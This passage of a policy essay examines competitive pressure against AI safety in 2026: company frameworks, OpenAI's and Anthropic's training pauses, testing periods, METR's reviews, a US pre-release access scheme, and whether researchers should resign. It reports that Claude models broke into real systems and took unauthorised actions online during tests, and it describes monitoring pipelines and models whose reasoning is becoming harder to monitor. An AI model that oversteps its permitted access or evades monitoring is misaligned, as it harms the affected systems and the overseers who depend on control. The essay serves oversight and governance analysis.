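- One country attacks another to stop it from getting AGI first.
- Rapid disruptions weaken society until it collapses.
- Competition leads people to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they can't take them back.

Technical research on alignment mainly addresses the danger of AGI pursuing its own goals. The other dangers could arise even if every system did what its owner wanted, so reducing them also requires treaties, laws and institutions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI leaves societies less time to adapt.

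A good reply to the claim that safety research will keep up with AI capabilities is that governance may not. Suppose that a dangerous capability, the research to control it and a treaty to govern it are each four years away. If AI doubles the speed of both capabilities research and safety research, the capability and the means of controlling it arrive in two years. The treaty still takes four, because governments have to build trust and legislatures have to vote, so the capability exists for two years before the treaty does.

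A catastrophe would also harm the company that wins the race, unlike a leak of other people's data. But this won't persuade a company that thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, and much of the dispute is about how likely one is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. They doubt that any opponent is certain to, and think that racing makes others more likely to race too.

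Their argument is strongest against an all-out race between countries. It applies less to a company choosing between two and four weeks of testing, where the extra danger is smaller and the competitor may be only a month behind.

### What companies promised to do

Frontier companies have published safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards a model with those capabilities must have. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

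Promises to stop at a certain level of danger can help with the competitive problem, because a company loses less by stopping there if it expects its competitors to do the same. But each company wrote its own framework and can rewrite it.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from AI. The new version allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would tell the public.

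In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. The company said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for, and that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

Critics still fault the company for this change. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews complaints by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety. Calvin also objected that a separate compliance framework contains no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility. He also listed measures that had helped safety and lost the company money, including strict filters against biological misuse and the delayed release of its Mythos model.

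Anthropic's explanation is partly reasonable, because a promise that the company would break under pressure is worth little. But competitors can't rely on a company that hasn't committed itself, so removing the promise also removed a small part of their reason to stop.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic paused

OpenAI's framework had its hardest test six months later. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. Fortune (2026) notes that the Preparedness Framework had committed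 OpenAI to a pause at this level, so the company did roughly what it had promised.

Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had never before paused training for safety reasons, though it had delayed releases. The newsletter *OpenAI Paces the Frontier* says the company held back GPT-4 for seven months to test alignment.

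OpenAI used the time to isolate the computers that run code written by its models and to cut off more of its research systems from the internet. It also expanded its monitoring. Simple detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

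This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, so a competitor that did no monitoring could do about a fifth more work with the same chips. A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year. The permanent safeguards may therefore put a company at a larger disadvantage than the pause that produced them.

It isn't clear how long this monitoring will keep working. It relies partly on the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and Fast Company Middle East reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Pachocki said that more capable models naturally write down less of their work in plain language, and that OpenAI needs new methods to make them write down more. OpenAI also said that Astra was less likely than earlier models to go rogue.

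Anthropic also paused some of its training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents, reported on 30 July, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. An outside company had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. According to OODA Loop, the pause covered the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, and a few of these were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring at the start of September.

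Anthropic also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, Axios reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This was sensible after the tests had caused break-ins, but it meant nobody was learning what those models could do to a computer network.

So companies can slow down for a few weeks, and it doesn't seem to have ruined either of them. Ruberry reports that OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after its first announcement and said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. But both companies had just had embarrassing incidents, which made rushing riskier, and they paused at about the same time. Neither pause shows that a company would accept a long delay while its main competitor kept going and nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model until at least January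 will be a better test, because Amodei says no incident prompted it.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's pause a good sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing means giving a company "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that takes. The article also warns that market pressure will partly decide how long such efforts last.

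In November METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). At double speed, a company that pauses for six weeks still does in a year what would have taken 92 weeks at the old rate. Such a pause can be very useful for fixing a particular fault, but it does little to slow overall progress.

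### How long companies test before release

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some people testing the newer o3 model had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

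More recently, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. For Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, METR (2026) again had ten business days, and used five tasks to judge how far the model might speed up AI research. These periods are longer than the shortest ones in the Financial Times report, but far shorter than the six months for GPT-4. Both figures come from one evaluator and concern one kind of danger, so they can't show whether testing as a whole has become shorter since 2025.

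Automated tests can now do in a day what once took people weeks, so a shorter testing period needn't mean less testing. But automation helps only with tests that somebody has already designed. GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its capabilities, possibly because they first had to think to look for them.

A lack of good tests can matter as much as a lack of time. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, which it said would require more hard tasks. Evaluators can develop such tasks before a new model exists, so funding that work all year might improve testing more than adding a week before each release, and it would not delay any releases.

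Evaluators also need information they can't get by testing. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic shared scores on 212 benchmarks with METR, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. Companies could at least publish how many days each outside tester had and what access they got. Competitors and customers could then see who was rushing, which is one condition for companies to sustain restraint without a contract.

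### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes assessments of how dangerous its models are. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act against people's wishes and contribute to a catastrophe. The company's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, rated the risk from misaligned models as low, one step higher.

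METR published a review of that judgement on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

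If the models were safe mainly because they couldn't do much harm, they will become less safe as Anthropic makes them more capable, unless the safeguards improve at least as quickly. This supports pacing better than chief executives' statements do, because it comes from outsiders who had read the company's full internal report.

The reviewers had read only that report, however, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Given the veto, the review's criticism is more believable than praise would have been.

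METR had much fuller access for a second review, published on 5 November, of the dangers of automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have passed the company's own early warning threshold. Disagreements like this make frameworks hard to rely on, because a promise to act at a threshold means little if the company also decides when it has reached that threshold.

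Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was protecting information that could "accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, and someone who wants to slow frontier AI development should probably accept it. But it means competition limits what the public can check as well as how long companies test, so readers have to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

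Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks the science is not yet good enough to support the audits of AI companies that people are discussing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on the tests. An auditor can confirm that a company stopped training for two weeks, but would find it much harder to confirm that the company was right to resume.

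### The American framework for access before release

A government could remove the pressure to release first by making every company wait. If no company may release a model for 30 days, none can gain by skipping tests to beat the others. The United States has moved towards this, though it has not fully acknowledged doing so.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order telling the national security agencies to build a secret test of AI models' hacking abilities. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers could then volunteer to have an unreleased model assessed. The government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, about twice as long as METR had with Anthropic's. The order says it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights'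 *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order still provides much of what a compulsory system would need, above all an official way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

On 12 June the Commerce Department went beyond asking and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Later in June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to customers the government had vetted. RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI went along with this but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

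Critics with quite different politics have reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as "'voluntary' in name only". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the government acted arbitrarily and after the model was already public. It also suggests that the government was punishing Anthropic for a quarrel over the military use of Claude.

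The government reportedly finished the framework in early August but hasn't published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, lists what outsiders don't know as a result, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating company may also share a model with other governments. Protect Democracy, a legal nonprofit, is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

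A company will wait more willingly if it knows that its competitors must wait as long, but it can't know that if the framework is unpublished. If officials can also favour one company over another, developers may put more effort into pleasing them than into testing. There is a good case for keeping the hacking tests secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do well on them, but there isn't a good case for hiding who has to take them.

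The scheme's legal basis is also doubtful. Just Security argues that the government would need a statute, either an existing one or a new one from Congress, to require licences, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt to require them without one.

Even a well-run version would come too late for problems that arise inside a company before release, as they did with OpenAI's long-running model. The wait also applies only to companies that America can influence. RANE warns that the wait could help Chinese competitors, although a one-month delay would use up only a small part of the American lead.

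### Resigning or staying

Employees can also make it harder for a company to rush, because frontier companies depend on a small number of experts. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He was back in charge within days, without any of them having to leave. The employees were defending Altman, and safety was not their main demand, but a threat on that scale could presumably also win a delay.

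People who resign one at a time have less influence. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024, saying that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up his team, and Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, the same month. His resignation drew attention to the problem, but there is little sign that it slowed either company.

By August 2026 several more people had left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. OpenAI announced its first training pause that month. The departures may have added to the pressure to pause, but OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's abilities.

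In October Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, wrote a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. There is a reasonable case for leaving. Safety researchers help a company release models sooner by fixing problems that would otherwise delay them, and their presence reassures customers and governments. Someone who leaves can speak more freely and work for an evaluator or a regulator.

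The case for staying at an AI company is that outsiders can't do much of the most useful work, such as building monitors, reading alerts and pausing training runs. If everyone who would do that work leaves, people who worry less will make those decisions. The employees' statement on pacing also got much of its authority from being signed by people who still worked at the companies.

Whether a researcher should leave an AI company depends a good deal on who would replace them. Suppose a safety researcher prevents 10 units of harm a year and her replacement would prevent 7. Her leaving would allow 3 more units of harm, so it is worthwhile only if she can prevent more than 3 from outside, for example by designing tests at METR. If the company wouldn't replace her, she would have to prevent more than 10. The calculation differs for someone who works on making models more capable, because their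 leaving might slow the company down a little whatever they do next. Bengio's advice therefore seems better suited to capability researchers who worry about safety than to safety researchers.

Employees may not keep this power for long. As AI does more of the companies' research, each resignation will delay the next model by less. A joint threat to leave would therefore have a better chance of winning a slower pace if employees made it while the companies still need them.
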